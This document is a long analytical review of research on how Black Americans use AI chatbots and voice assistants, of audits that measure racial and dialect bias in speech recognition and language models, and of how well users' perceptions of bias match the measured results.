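| | Black: hurt | Black: help | Black: not sure | White: hurt | White: help | White: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
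| Loneliness | 30 | 21 | 34 | 43 | 16 | 28 |
| Depression | 25 | 16 | 40 | 39 | 14 | 34 |
| Stress | 21 | 23 | 36 | 31 | 19 | 33 |

Black adults were 10 to 14 percentage points less likely than white adults to think chatbots hurt people. They were not clearly more likely to think chatbots help, since those differences were all within the margin of error. This pattern resembles their views on AI in general.

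The questions were about people in general who use chatbots for support. A Black respondent could think chatbots help most people with stress and still expect worse advice for themselves, so the results are not evidence that Black adults see little racial bias in mental health chatbots.

In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of people who had not. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. Here too, some people had used AI but had little or no trust in it (38% of users).

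### Word In Black's report

Gore wrote in *WIB Report* on 3 December 2026 that Black Americans turn to AI for mental health support because of gaps in access to care, yet fear that the technology is racially biased. The article reports new research by Word In Black, a group of Black news publishers. BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health* reports that nearly 70% of Black adults use ChatGPT and that many turn to chatbots for support with stress and discrimination.

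The figures probably come from a survey that Word In Black's research division opened to any Black adult who wanted to take it. The St. Louis American published the invitation, which described the survey as confidential and about five minutes long. It asked readers whether they would trust a chatbot in a crisis and whether they thought the people building these tools understood their experience.

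If this is the source, the 70% figure does not apply to Black adults in general. In the random sample surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues, only 49% of Black adults used any chatbot. People who answer an online invitation to a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than most people, and may have stronger opinions about it. The invitation's question about who builds the tools could also have made them think about racial bias before they began.

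The survey is still evidence that people can hold both views at once, which the workshops also found. But the claim that access gaps cause this use needs better evidence, such as the reasons given by a random sample of Black users.

### When heavy use would be harmful

High use could look like success to a company that sells a mental health chatbot. Parker and colleagues warn against this conclusion and describe a situation they call "harmful reliance". It has four conditions:

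- People in a disadvantaged group use the tool more than people in advantaged groups do.
- The tool harms their well-being.
- It works less well than ordinary health care.
- Ordinary health care is easier to get, more widely used or more effective for advantaged groups.

KFF's poll suggests that Black adults meet the first condition for mental health, and Parker and colleagues cite research showing that Black adults have less access to care. The condition about harm matters most. A chatbot that is much worse than a therapist can still be better than nothing for someone who cannot see one. It does harm if it gives dangerous advice or keeps people from care they could have had.

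Existing surveys provide little evidence about either kind of harm. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who used AI for mental health later saw a professional about it, but nobody knows how many of the rest would have gone if they had not asked a chatbot. Among all those who used AI for mental health, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but bad advice could also satisfy them if P11 is right that ChatGPT tells people what they want to hear. Researchers can audit whether chatbots answer Black users with less empathy, but to find out whether the advice leaves people better or worse off, they would need to follow Black users over time and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot to ask.

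## Effects reported for Black communities

A community effect changes something that members of a group share, such as their language, their reputation or their chance of being heard, so it can reach people who have never used the technology. Many individual effects added together are not a community effect. If a voice assistant wastes five minutes a week for each of 1,000 Black users, together they lose about 83 hours a week, but each of them would lose the same five minutes if no other Black person used it.

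When individual AAE speakers switch to mainstream English for a voice assistant, their choices can also affect other AAE speakers. Suppose AAE speakers make 1,000 of every 10,000 requests but use mainstream English for 800 of them. Only 2% of the recorded requests then contain AAE, so software trained on them learns little of it and works worse even for speakers who never code-switch, and one person can't fix this by refusing to switch. Google seems to have this problem. Heldreth (2023), a Google researcher, writes in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that recordings from the company's products rarely contain natural AAE.

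### Worse service, demeaning portrayals and loss of control

When a system works less well for one group than for others, the harm extends to the community if other people rely on the system to find or understand what the group says. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives the example of a search engine that uses automatic captions to find videos. If the captions contain more errors for one group, searches will miss more of that group's videos, so its speakers will have more trouble reaching an audience and other people will hear fewer of their opinions.

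Companies may accept worse service for a group they don't see as customers. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) quotes an account of an employee working on several English dialects who asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is only one anecdote, but a decision made for that reason would affect Black customers of every income.

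A demeaning portrayal affects what other people think of a group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English (AAE) is scarce in the text used to train language models, and that much of the AAE text there misrepresents or stereotypes its speakers. Some of it is song lyrics from the web. If a chatbot learns AAE mainly from lyrics, a white user who asks for a Black character may get a caricature, which can harm Black people even when none are present.

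Communities lose control when outsiders collect, use or sell their language or data without their agreement. For example, people on Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users, write many of their posts for each other, but anyone can read most of them. *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* proposes an ethical checklist for studying such networks, partly because existing guidelines neglect the extraction of data from closed communities.

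Fixing one harm can make another worse. For example, a company could improve speech recognition for African American English by using recordings it took without permission, which would reduce the community's control over recordings of its speech.

### Interviews with 19 speakers of AAE

Cunningham and colleagues studied how the errors that language technologies make with AAE affect the people who speak it. Between July and September 2021, they interviewed 12 women and seven men, all African American speakers of AAE, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Participants lived in 11 states and were 40 years old on average. The researchers recruited them through social media, word of mouth and a large technology company's message boards for affinity groups.

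Most participants talked about voice assistants and smart speakers. They described coping with failures by correcting the output, code-switching in advance, asking someone else to speak, or typing instead. Cunningham and colleagues call this "invisible labor" because ordinary tests do not count it. Such tests can measure how many words the software got wrong, but not how often someone rewrote a message or gave up and typed it.

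Participants often took failures as a judgement on African American English (AAE) itself. P5 objected that Grammarly treated AAE as a typo and said, "I meant what I said." The same corrections were welcome in other settings. In the interviews about writing tools, P10 said they turned autocorrect off for text messages but loved it for email.

Many participants blamed the people or the data behind the technology. P1 assumed there were no Black programmers "in the room". P2 was reluctant to call the technology racist and distinguished racism from ignorance, but thought ignorance could still produce discrimination. P7 doubted that hiring alone would help, because Black employees might not feel comfortable raising the issue.

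The interviews are good evidence of what this work involves, but not of how common it is. Cunningham and colleagues give no counts for their themes. The interview guide also included a question about what participants saw as "the connection" between bias in society and their bad experiences with technology, which implies that there is one. People who work at a technology company, or know someone who does, are probably more likely than others to think of training data as the cause.

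The guide included a question about what participants' communities could gain from working with technology companies. This was the question most closely related to community effects, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report the answers.

### Effects beyond the person speaking

Participants in several studies described effects on families, on other Black people or on Black culture. The table separates what people experienced themselves from what they observed in others or feared.

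| Reported effect | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter or someone else talks to the Google Home for a parent | Cunningham and colleagues | Experienced |
| Older adults avoid AAE when they talk to a device | Harrington and colleagues | Experienced |
| A researcher spends extra time correcting transcripts of Black patients | Cunningham and colleagues | Experienced |
| Certain voices push "us" to accept a standard of good English | Cunningham and colleagues | Experienced and observed in others |
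| Researchers often gain more from vulnerable communities than participants do | Williams, in Washingtonian | Observed in others |
| Writing tools could "further minoritize" Black culture | Basoah and colleagues | Feared |

The researcher's experience shows most clearly how bias could affect Black communities. P8, the researcher, interviewed Black patients for a living and often had to correct the transcripts by hand. If these corrections make studies of Black patients take longer, the same budget will pay for fewer studies, and medical researchers will learn less about people who may never have used a voice assistant. P8 reported the extra work but did not say it had led to fewer interviews.

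There is little evidence that machines pressure children to speak differently. One participant, P11, let a daughter talk to the Google Home because "it never understands", but did not give her age or say that she changed her speech. The evidence about children comes mostly from schools. According to an article from AFT, a teachers' union, many African American students report hearing people call their language "broken" or "uneducated". A smart speaker that understands a child only when the child speaks mainstream English might reinforce that message, but none of these participants reported this.

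No participants reported losing access to an essential service because it required voice or chat. P5 and P18 grew tired of dictating, but they could type. The Atlanta survey respondent who kept saying "representative" to an automated phone line eventually reached a human. If that line had no human option, it could shut out people whose speech it cannot recognise, particularly those who also have trouble reading or typing.

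Concern about outsiders profiting from AAE also comes mainly from researchers. The closest comment from a participant came in the chatbot experiment, where one person disliked AI using AAE when the programmer was not Black. That person was talking about who has the right to use AAE and did not mention money.

Correcting a voice assistant may not make the next conversation easier. One participant, P2, complained that Alexa was "learning from everybody, just not me". If corrections did improve Alexa for other speakers of African American English, they would help the community, but they would also be unpaid work for Amazon.

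### Project Elevate Black Voices

Google and Howard University tried to solve the shortage of natural recordings by paying people for them. They announced Project Elevate Black Voices in September 2023 and released a dataset of 600 hours of speech in June 2025.

To collect the speech, the team organised events in several cities, according to Howard University. Black panellists who lived and worked locally discussed Black culture, technology and AI with the audience, and at the end the team invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. Participants answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599, according to Washingtonian. More than 530 people took part, recording a little over an hour each on average.

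A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings, and Howard's experts on AAE worked with the transcribers. One of them, David Green, told Heldreth that AAE is "not something people always want to share, at least not consciously". The team therefore helped participants draw on experiences that would bring out their regional dialects. This probably produced more natural speech than recordings of people talking to Siri. But people may still speak differently when describing a hobby for a research project than when telling a phone to call a relative, so Google will have to check that the data helps with ordinary commands.

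The two organisations have different roles and rights:

- Howard owns the dataset, decides who may license it, recruited the participants and maintains the collection.
- Google paid for the project, provided the recording infrastructure and studied what the community wanted. It may use the data in its commercial products.
- Researchers at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) can apply to use the data for specific projects.
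- Everyone else must wait. Howard says it will consider other organisations later and give priority to those that share the project's values.

These rules prevent Apple and Amazon from using the recordings for Siri and Alexa, the assistants in many of the complaints. In the 2020 test that Washingtonian cites, Google already had the smallest gap in error rates of the three companies. The restriction protects contributors from misuse, but many Black users will not benefit from the recordings unless Howard widens access.

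Little has been published about what contributors thought. Howard, Google and Washingtonian quote the project's leaders instead. Lucretia Williams, who led the project at Howard, wanted the events to be a safe place for "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy", which suggests she expected people to have some. Her colleague Gloria Washington said Black users often feel "othered" when they have to accommodate technology. Neither statement shows why contributors took part, whether they were satisfied with the answers they got, or whether they would take part again.

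### Who can give permission for a dialect

People can consent to the use of their own recordings, but no one owns the accent they share with others. A company could use recordings of 530 people to build a synthetic voice that sounds like millions more who never agreed to this. Individual consent is therefore not enough to decide who should control AAE data.

Howard's approach makes a Black institution the steward. Critics could object that Black Americans did not choose Howard to represent them, and that a university may find it hard to refuse a company whose money it depends on. Supporters could reply that someone has to make the decisions, and that a university with a long history in Black communities is a better choice than Google or no steward at all. Howard's ownership also gives it some power over Google, because Google needs a licence.

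Owning the recordings is only one part of controlling them. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), which concerns recordings of queer speakers, recommends that a community also decide what uses to allow, how to store the data and how people can withdraw it. Howard's rules cover who may use the recordings, but neither Howard's release nor Google's announcement explains how contributors can withdraw them. Withdrawal is easiest before a company trains a model, because deleting a recording afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it.

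*AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023), hosted by Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, describes 231 items, including lyrics, books and social media posts, that speakers of African American English compiled for other speakers and for developers. Anyone can download them. The page limits them to research but also places them under the MIT License, which normally allows commercial use. Open access lets independent Black developers start work immediately, but it also lets companies use the collection without giving anything back.

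Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues reviewed 44 publications for *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) and found that work on community consent and the governance of African American English speech data was underdeveloped.

### The NAACP's health report

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the drug company Sanofi warned in *AI Fluency is a Challenge on Both Sides of the Exam Room* (November 2026) that AI could widen racial gaps in health if Black communities continue to have too few clinics, poor internet access and reason to fear bias. The report covers AI throughout health care, including the software doctors use, so only part of it concerns chatbots.

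San Bernardino American News' *New NAACP Report Warns AI Could Deepen Health Disparities in Black Communities* (2026) gives the main evidence:

- All 154,000 Black residents of the Mississippi Delta live more than 25 miles from a hospital with a rating of four or five stars.
- Some 3.8 million Black Americans have no broadband at home.
- Nearly two-thirds of Black adults consider racial bias a major problem in health care, and one-third expect AI to make it worse.
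- Among people who use AI for health information, 19% did so because they could not afford to see a provider.

The report also draws on a survey of nearly 23,000 people. The NAACP (2026) described it in March as an assessment of community health resources, so the answers are not evidence about AI in particular. The news article does not name the surveys behind the figures on bias. The 19% figure probably comes from KFF's poll, which has the same figure.

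The evidence that health care is unequal is stronger than the evidence that AI will make it more so. The 19% figure could even mean that chatbots might narrow the gap, if they give useful advice to people who cannot afford a doctor. Expectations are also mixed, since two-thirds of Black adults did not say that AI would make bias worse.

AI can help everyone and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 80% of patients near a good hospital and 50% of those far from one. If AI raises these rates to 90% and 55%, both groups are better off, but the gap grows from 30 to 35 percentage points. So the NAACP's warning is compatible with its hopes for the technology. To test the warning, researchers would need to compare health outcomes before and after clinics or patients adopt AI, in places with good and poor access to care.

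### Benefits people report or hope for

In *Building a Healthier Future*, the NAACP hopes that AI will find diseases earlier and bring care to rural areas. The NAACP also calls, in a resolution, for educational software that suits African American students' different needs. The adults in Parker and colleagues' workshops had similar hopes for health care. The developers of Black-led chatbots hope to give users better information about Black history and businesses.

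Project Elevate Black Voices has already brought some benefits, whether or not Google's software improves. Participants received money, a Black-owned company received work, and HBCU researchers got access to data before most of their competitors. Washington hopes that a consortium of HBCUs will eventually work on technology for Black people. That would benefit the wider community, because the skills and data would remain available to people who took no part in the project.

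### Changes over time

None of the studies described so far has measured an effect on a whole community over time. The diary study lasted two weeks, and Cunningham and colleagues interviewed each person once. Pew and other organisations have repeated some surveys, but these track what individuals do and think. They cannot show whether voice assistants have changed how families speak, or whether chatbots have changed what other Americans think of Black people.

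Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting how often people correct a system, type instead of speaking, or code-switch. Researchers could repeat these counts every year, but a fall in code-switching would be hard to interpret on its own, because schools and employers might have become more accepting of African American English (AAE) over the same period.

Howard's licensing rules may allow a better test, because for now Google can train its software on the new recordings and its main competitors cannot. If better recognition encourages people to speak naturally, AAE should become more common in requests to Google's assistant than in requests to Siri or Alexa. Researchers would need recordings of users' requests from before and after that training, with the users' permission, and would have to account for other updates to all three assistants. A difference would be evidence that better recognition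 can help reverse the shortage of AAE in companies' recordings.

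## Whether perceived bias matches measured bias

People can be right or wrong when they judge an assistant to be biased or fair. Suppose a Black man asks his phone to call his cousin Deshawn, and it calls Shawn from work instead.

| | The assistant fails Black callers more often | The assistant fails everyone equally often |
|---|---|---|
| He blames his accent | Bias perceived and present | Bias perceived but absent |
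| He blames the traffic noise | Bias present but unnoticed | Neither |

Measured bias is a pattern across many calls, so a single error cannot show it. A Black caller can therefore be right that the assistant is biased but wrong that bias caused a particular call to fail, since the call might have failed for a white caller too.

He can rarely tell which case he is in, because he never finds out what would have happened if someone else had made the same call. This problem is called attributional ambiguity. With a chatbot, even seeing a friend's answer to the same question would not resolve it, since a chatbot can answer the same person differently on two occasions. Audits address this by comparing hundreds or thousands of results.

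### The 2020 test of speech recognition

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five companies' software made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%).

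To see what this means for a spoken command, treat each word as an independent chance of error. The chance that all n words come through correctly is then

(1 − WER)^n

For eight words, this is 0.65^8, or about 3%, for a Black speaker and 0.81^8, or about 19%, for a white speaker.

These figures are too pessimistic for everyday commands, because conversation is harder to transcribe than commands are. Errors also tend to cluster, which leaves more sentences intact. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases that both Black and white speakers happened to say, such as "and my mother was a". For these, the five error rates average 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers. At those rates, an eight-word command would be transcribed perfectly 18% of the time for a Black speaker and 45% for a white speaker.

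Users would have noticed failures this frequent, but they would not have noticed that other people had fewer. A few dozen comparisons at home could have revealed a gap this large, although one would prove little. If a Black user and a white friend each gave the same eight-word command, it would work for the friend alone about 37 times in 100 and for the user alone about 10 times.

Someone who knew about the gap still could not attribute every error to it. The software made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, so 16 of the 35, or 46%, were above the white rate. The other 54% would be expected even if the software had worked as well for Black speakers as it did for white speakers.

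The gap could also have causes other than race or dialect. The Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California. Interviewers in Princeville, North Carolina, where error rates were highest, had recorded on cassette tape. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) links the gap to recording quality as well as dialect.

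Tape recording cannot fully explain the higher error rates, though, because the interviews in Washington, DC, were digital and still had a median error rate of 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest features of African American English (AAE), and their median was only 20%, so a Black user there who said that voice software worked as well for them as for anyone else might have been right.

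In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided regional differences by comparing people from the Pacific Northwest who said the same words. In tests from 2022, four companies' software had an average error rate of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's gap was 10 percentage points, while IBM's software had the same error rate for both groups. With only four speakers per group, one unusual voice could change these results considerably.

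### Speech recognition in 2026

In the newest comparison of Black and white speakers, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (September 2026), Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar connected part of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser to a language model and tested the result on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings from Meta. The word error rate was 27.2% for Black speakers and 20.6% for white speakers.

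That system was experimental, and released software does much better on the same collection. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models that anyone can download. They say the recordings are of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. With all nine models, Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups, and the gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for eight of the models.

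The table shows the eight-word calculation for the old and new results. The last column gives the share of Black speakers' errors above white speakers' error rate.

| Test | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Perfect command, Black speakers | Perfect command, white speakers | Errors above white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, interviews | 35% | 19% | 3% | 19% | 46% |
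| Koenecke and colleagues, identical phrases | 19.4% | 9.6% | 18% | 45% | 51% |
| Kolluri and colleagues, experimental system | 27.2% | 20.6% | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 49% | 80% | 67% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 42% | 45% | 8% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine models for both groups. A Black user would encounter far fewer errors with it than in 2020, but about two-thirds of those errors would be in excess of the rate for white users. With Whisper-large-v3, the one model without a clear gap, the same user would encounter slightly more errors, but few would be due to bias. Users of the two models could therefore have similar experiences and both blame bias, but only the Qwen user would be mostly right. Few users know which speech recogniser an app uses.

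These tests are an imperfect guide to everyday use. They did not include Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT's voice mode, and people speak differently when they read aloud. Participants also recorded themselves on mobile devices, so differences in phones or background noise could explain some of the gap.

An update can lower a system's average error rate while raising the rate for one group. Kolluri and colleagues removed two of the 32 layers in the part of their system that processes sound, which reduces the computing power it needs. The overall WER fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. A company that checked only the average would see an improvement. No single user would notice the increase either, since it adds about one error in every 110 words.

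Averages can also hide which errors people complain about. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers through five speech recognisers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping the last sound of a consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected that one word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

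Users may care more about the smaller error. Someone who says "She happy" may not mind a transcript that reads "She is happy", but a transcript with "tess" instead of "test" can make a search for the nearest test centre fail.

### Prejudice that a chatbot does not show

The best-known audit of written AI, published by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in 2024, found a bias that users could easily miss. Gupta describes the audit in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*. When the researchers asked models to complete statements about Black people, ChatGPT chose flattering words, with an average rating of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to +2. They then showed the models more than 2,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) or standard English and asked for words to describe the writers. ChatGPT's words for the AAE writers averaged −1.2.

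The models also tended to match AAE writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook rather than professor. When sentencing an imaginary murderer, they chose the death penalty about 28% of the time if the murderer's tweets were in AAE and 23% if they were in standard English. Training with human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but left the hidden prejudice almost unchanged.

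A user who suspected bias and asked ChatGPT what it thought of Black people would have been wrongly reassured. A job applicant whose letter went to such a model would see only a rejection. But the audit tested how ChatGPT describes a stranger, which is a different task from helping a user, so it does not show that ChatGPT gave writers of African American English worse answers in ordinary conversation. The audit of AI companions with a stated race has a similar limit.

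Software that detects emotions can have the same kind of hidden bias. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people label 875 tweets from Los Angeles and compared the labels with several models' answers. SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in mainstream English and 60% of those in AAE. The GPT models in the study also made this mistake more than twice as often for AAE.

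For tweets with many AAE features, the labels treated as correct came from only three Black annotators fluent in AAE. Three people cannot represent all AAE speakers, but these three do not seem to have been unusually reluctant to label emotion, since they generally found more of it than the outside annotators did, except for disgust in AAE tweets. Swearing influenced the outside annotators and the models more than it influenced these three.

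People can notice such a label only if the software visibly acts on it. Someone who jokes with a chatbot and gets the reply "I can hear that you're upset" has a clue that it misread the joke. But if software labels a customer's complaint hostile and moves it to the bottom of a queue, the customer sees no sign of the label.

Speech recognition errors can also harm people without their knowledge. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that scores how well tutors talk to students. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when it used automatic ones. Training the recogniser on Black speech reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A tutor who received only the score could not know that a better transcript would have raised it.

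### Chatbots' use and understanding of AAE

Users are in a much better position to judge a chatbot's imitation of AAE, because they can compare it with their own speech. Dunlap and McCoy counted grammatical features in text from three models and in interviews with AAE speakers. In every 10,000 sentences, the speakers said "ain't" about 85 times. Google's Gemma used it 254 times in imitation interviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used it less than once. All three models used habitual "be" less often than the speakers did, between 5 and 14 times compared with 30.

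A fluent speaker could notice Gemma's overuse of "ain't" within a few paragraphs. This supports the interviewee who found ChatGPT's version of her gossip almost disrespectful, although she was judging a different model. But nobody could notice that "be" was missing from a short reply, because even the human speakers used it only about once in 330 sentences.

It is harder to judge whether a chatbot has understood AAE, because a user who gets a reply in standard English can't tell whether the model missed the dialect or recognised it but didn't use it. De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected at best 98% of the AAE features in their excerpts when it could reason first, though about 15% of its detections were wrong. Without reasoning, up to half were wrong.

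In an experiment that De Timmerman and colleagues also cite, Lin and others tested models on reasoning problems rewritten in AAE. Models did worse on the rewritten versions, and considerably worse when people had written the AAE than when a program had added it by rule. This may be the most important bias that users cannot see. Someone who asks in AAE how to split a bill and gets the wrong total has no reason to suspect that the same question in standard English would have gotten the right one.

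### Empathy in mental health replies

In 2024, researchers from MIT, New York University and UCLA tested chatbots for racial differences in empathy. According to MIT's *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* (2024), they used posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit. Some posters stated their race, as in "I am a 32yo Black woman", while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning natural hair.

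GPT-4's replies to Black posters were 2% to 15% less empathetic than its replies to white posters or posters whose race was unknown. Two clinical psychologists rated replies to a sample of 50 posts without knowing who had written them, and found GPT-4's more empathetic overall than those of Reddit users. GPT-4 was also less affected by signs of race than the Reddit users were, except when the poster was a Black woman.

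A Black poster could therefore receive a kinder reply than most people would have written and still receive less empathy than a white poster. The poster would probably be satisfied, which is one reason we can learn little about bias from high satisfaction with mental health chatbots. The difference disappeared when the researchers told GPT-4 to take the poster's demographic details into account, so this bias may be fairly easy to fix once someone has measured it.

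### Bias that people heard in random replies

People can also perceive bias where there is none. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, 24 people read requests aloud and heard replies from an AI. For some requests, software first changed the accent or gender of their voice. The researchers chose the replies beforehand and assigned them at random, so the voice could not have influenced which reply a participant heard.

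Some participants still perceived bias. One wrote that "my accent made the AI reaction change", and another that the AI took the issue more seriously when the voice was male. They were wrong about the replies they heard, but may have been right about such systems in general. In a separate test, the same researchers gave three models identical requests in 12 synthetic voices, and one model stayed closer to the topic for an Eastern European woman's voice than for a man's.

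The study did not recruit Black users or test AAE, so it cannot show how often Black users perceive bias where there is none. Participants also knew that their voice had changed, which may have led them to look for a difference. The result does show that people can sincerely believe a voice affected a reply when it did not.

Racial differences in people's reactions do not prove unequal treatment either. In the scripted experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, the same errors upset Black participants more than white participants.

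### Whether users' reports are good evidence of bias

The argument for relying on what users say has four premises:

1. Black users notice when a system serves them badly.
2. They can usually tell when race or dialect is the reason.
3. The people researchers hear from resemble other Black users.
4. The systems they describe resemble the ones people use now.

If all four are true, widespread reports of bias are good evidence that current systems are biased.

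Users can notice a misdialled call, but not a hidden emotion label or a slightly colder reply. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair. The complaints people do make are no weaker as evidence, and if anything, this suggests there should be more of them.

The second premise faces the objection that people find what they expect. How much this matters depends on how often people would report bias if there were none:

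odds of bias after a report = odds before × (chance of a report if bias is present / chance of a report if it is absent)

Suppose 60% of Black users would report bias in a biased system, and 40% would report it in a fair one because they expect it. Someone who thought bias 50% likely should then raise that to 60% after one report. If only 10% would report bias in a fair system, the figure rises to 86%. None of the studies measured either reporting rate. Further reports add less evidence than this calculation suggests if the users have all read the same news story.

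Expectation is a less convincing explanation when reports contain details that fit the audits. Some participants in the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues thought that voice technology worked better for people without an accent or with standard English, not simply for white people. Similarly, Koenecke and colleagues found that error rates rose with the number of AAE features and were low in Rochester. The agreement is not fully independent, though, because Mengesha worked on both studies and participants in 2021 could have heard about the 2020 results.

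Users can also recognize errors that outsiders miss. Dorn and colleagues' annotators who did not speak AAE judged its emotions differently from those who did, so an audit designed only by outsiders could have counted the models' mistakes as correct. Someone who doesn't know that "been" can refer to the distant past may approve a transcript that an AAE speaker would reject. Knowing the dialect makes users good judges of whether a system understood them, but it helps them less in deciding why the system failed. People who know their own dialect well can still blame themselves, as some of Liang and Wassink's respondents did.

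The main objection to the third premise is selection, since the diary study included only people who already blamed errors on their speech. But selection can also hide bias, because studies of regular users leave out people who have given up on voice assistants. Liang and Wassink cite research by Pospisil and others in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much trouble said they would never return to them.

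The fourth premise is doubtful for any particular product, since most of the detailed reports concern assistants from before 2022. It is more plausible for speech recognition in general, because eight of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested still had a clear gap. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between standard accents and the accent with the most errors shrank reliably in only two of eight datasets. Those datasets mostly cover people who learned English as a second language, not AAE speakers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that newer software has solved the problem.

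The evidence that perceived bias matches measured bias is strongest for speech, where many users' reports agree with several audits. It is weaker for written answers, where users can judge the language but not how someone else would have been treated. Even a reliable complaint about a system in general is weak evidence of what caused a particular error.

### A study that would settle it

Existing research compares one group's reports of bias with tests that use other people's voices or invented messages. A better study would test the systems on the requests that group complained about.

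Researchers could recruit a random sample of Black and white adults for a study of "everyday technology", without mentioning bias. For a month, participants would let the researchers record their requests to a voice assistant and a chatbot. Each evening they would mark any exchange that went badly and say why in their own words. The researchers would wait until the end to ask directly about race and dialect.

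The researchers would then repeat every exchange whose result a participant had blamed on race or dialect, along with a random sample of the others. For speech, they could use the voice conversion method in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* to change the accent but keep the words. They would also convert each recording to another Black voice to check whether the conversion itself causes errors. For typed requests, AAE speakers would rewrite the message in standard English or remove signs of race, without changing the request itself.

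Repeating a request once would not be enough, because the answers vary. If the request failed in 12 of 20 attempts with a Black voice and 3 of 20 with a white one, race or dialect would be a likely cause. If it failed 12 times with each, the test would show poor performance but no bias. Judges, including speakers of African American English, would rate the answers without knowing which version of the request had produced them.

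Suppose the results for 1,000 exchanges with Black users, after scaling up the random sample, were as follows.

| | Test finds bias | Test finds no bias |
|---|---|---|
| User reported bias | 40 | 20 |
| User did not report bias | 60 | 880 |

In this invented example, 40 of the 60 reports are correct (two-thirds), while 60 of the 940 exchanges nobody complained about are biased (6%). Reports would be a good way to find bias but a bad way to measure how much there is, because users missed 60 of the 100 biased exchanges. The figures for speech and text would probably differ, so researchers should report them separately.

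The older adults' recorded sessions with a Google Home came closest to this design, but no one repeated their requests in another voice. A new study would have to repeat requests within days, before the company updated the software, and with the user's saved preferences and earlier conversations in place. Otherwise, a different answer might result from a change in the software or saved data rather than the voice.
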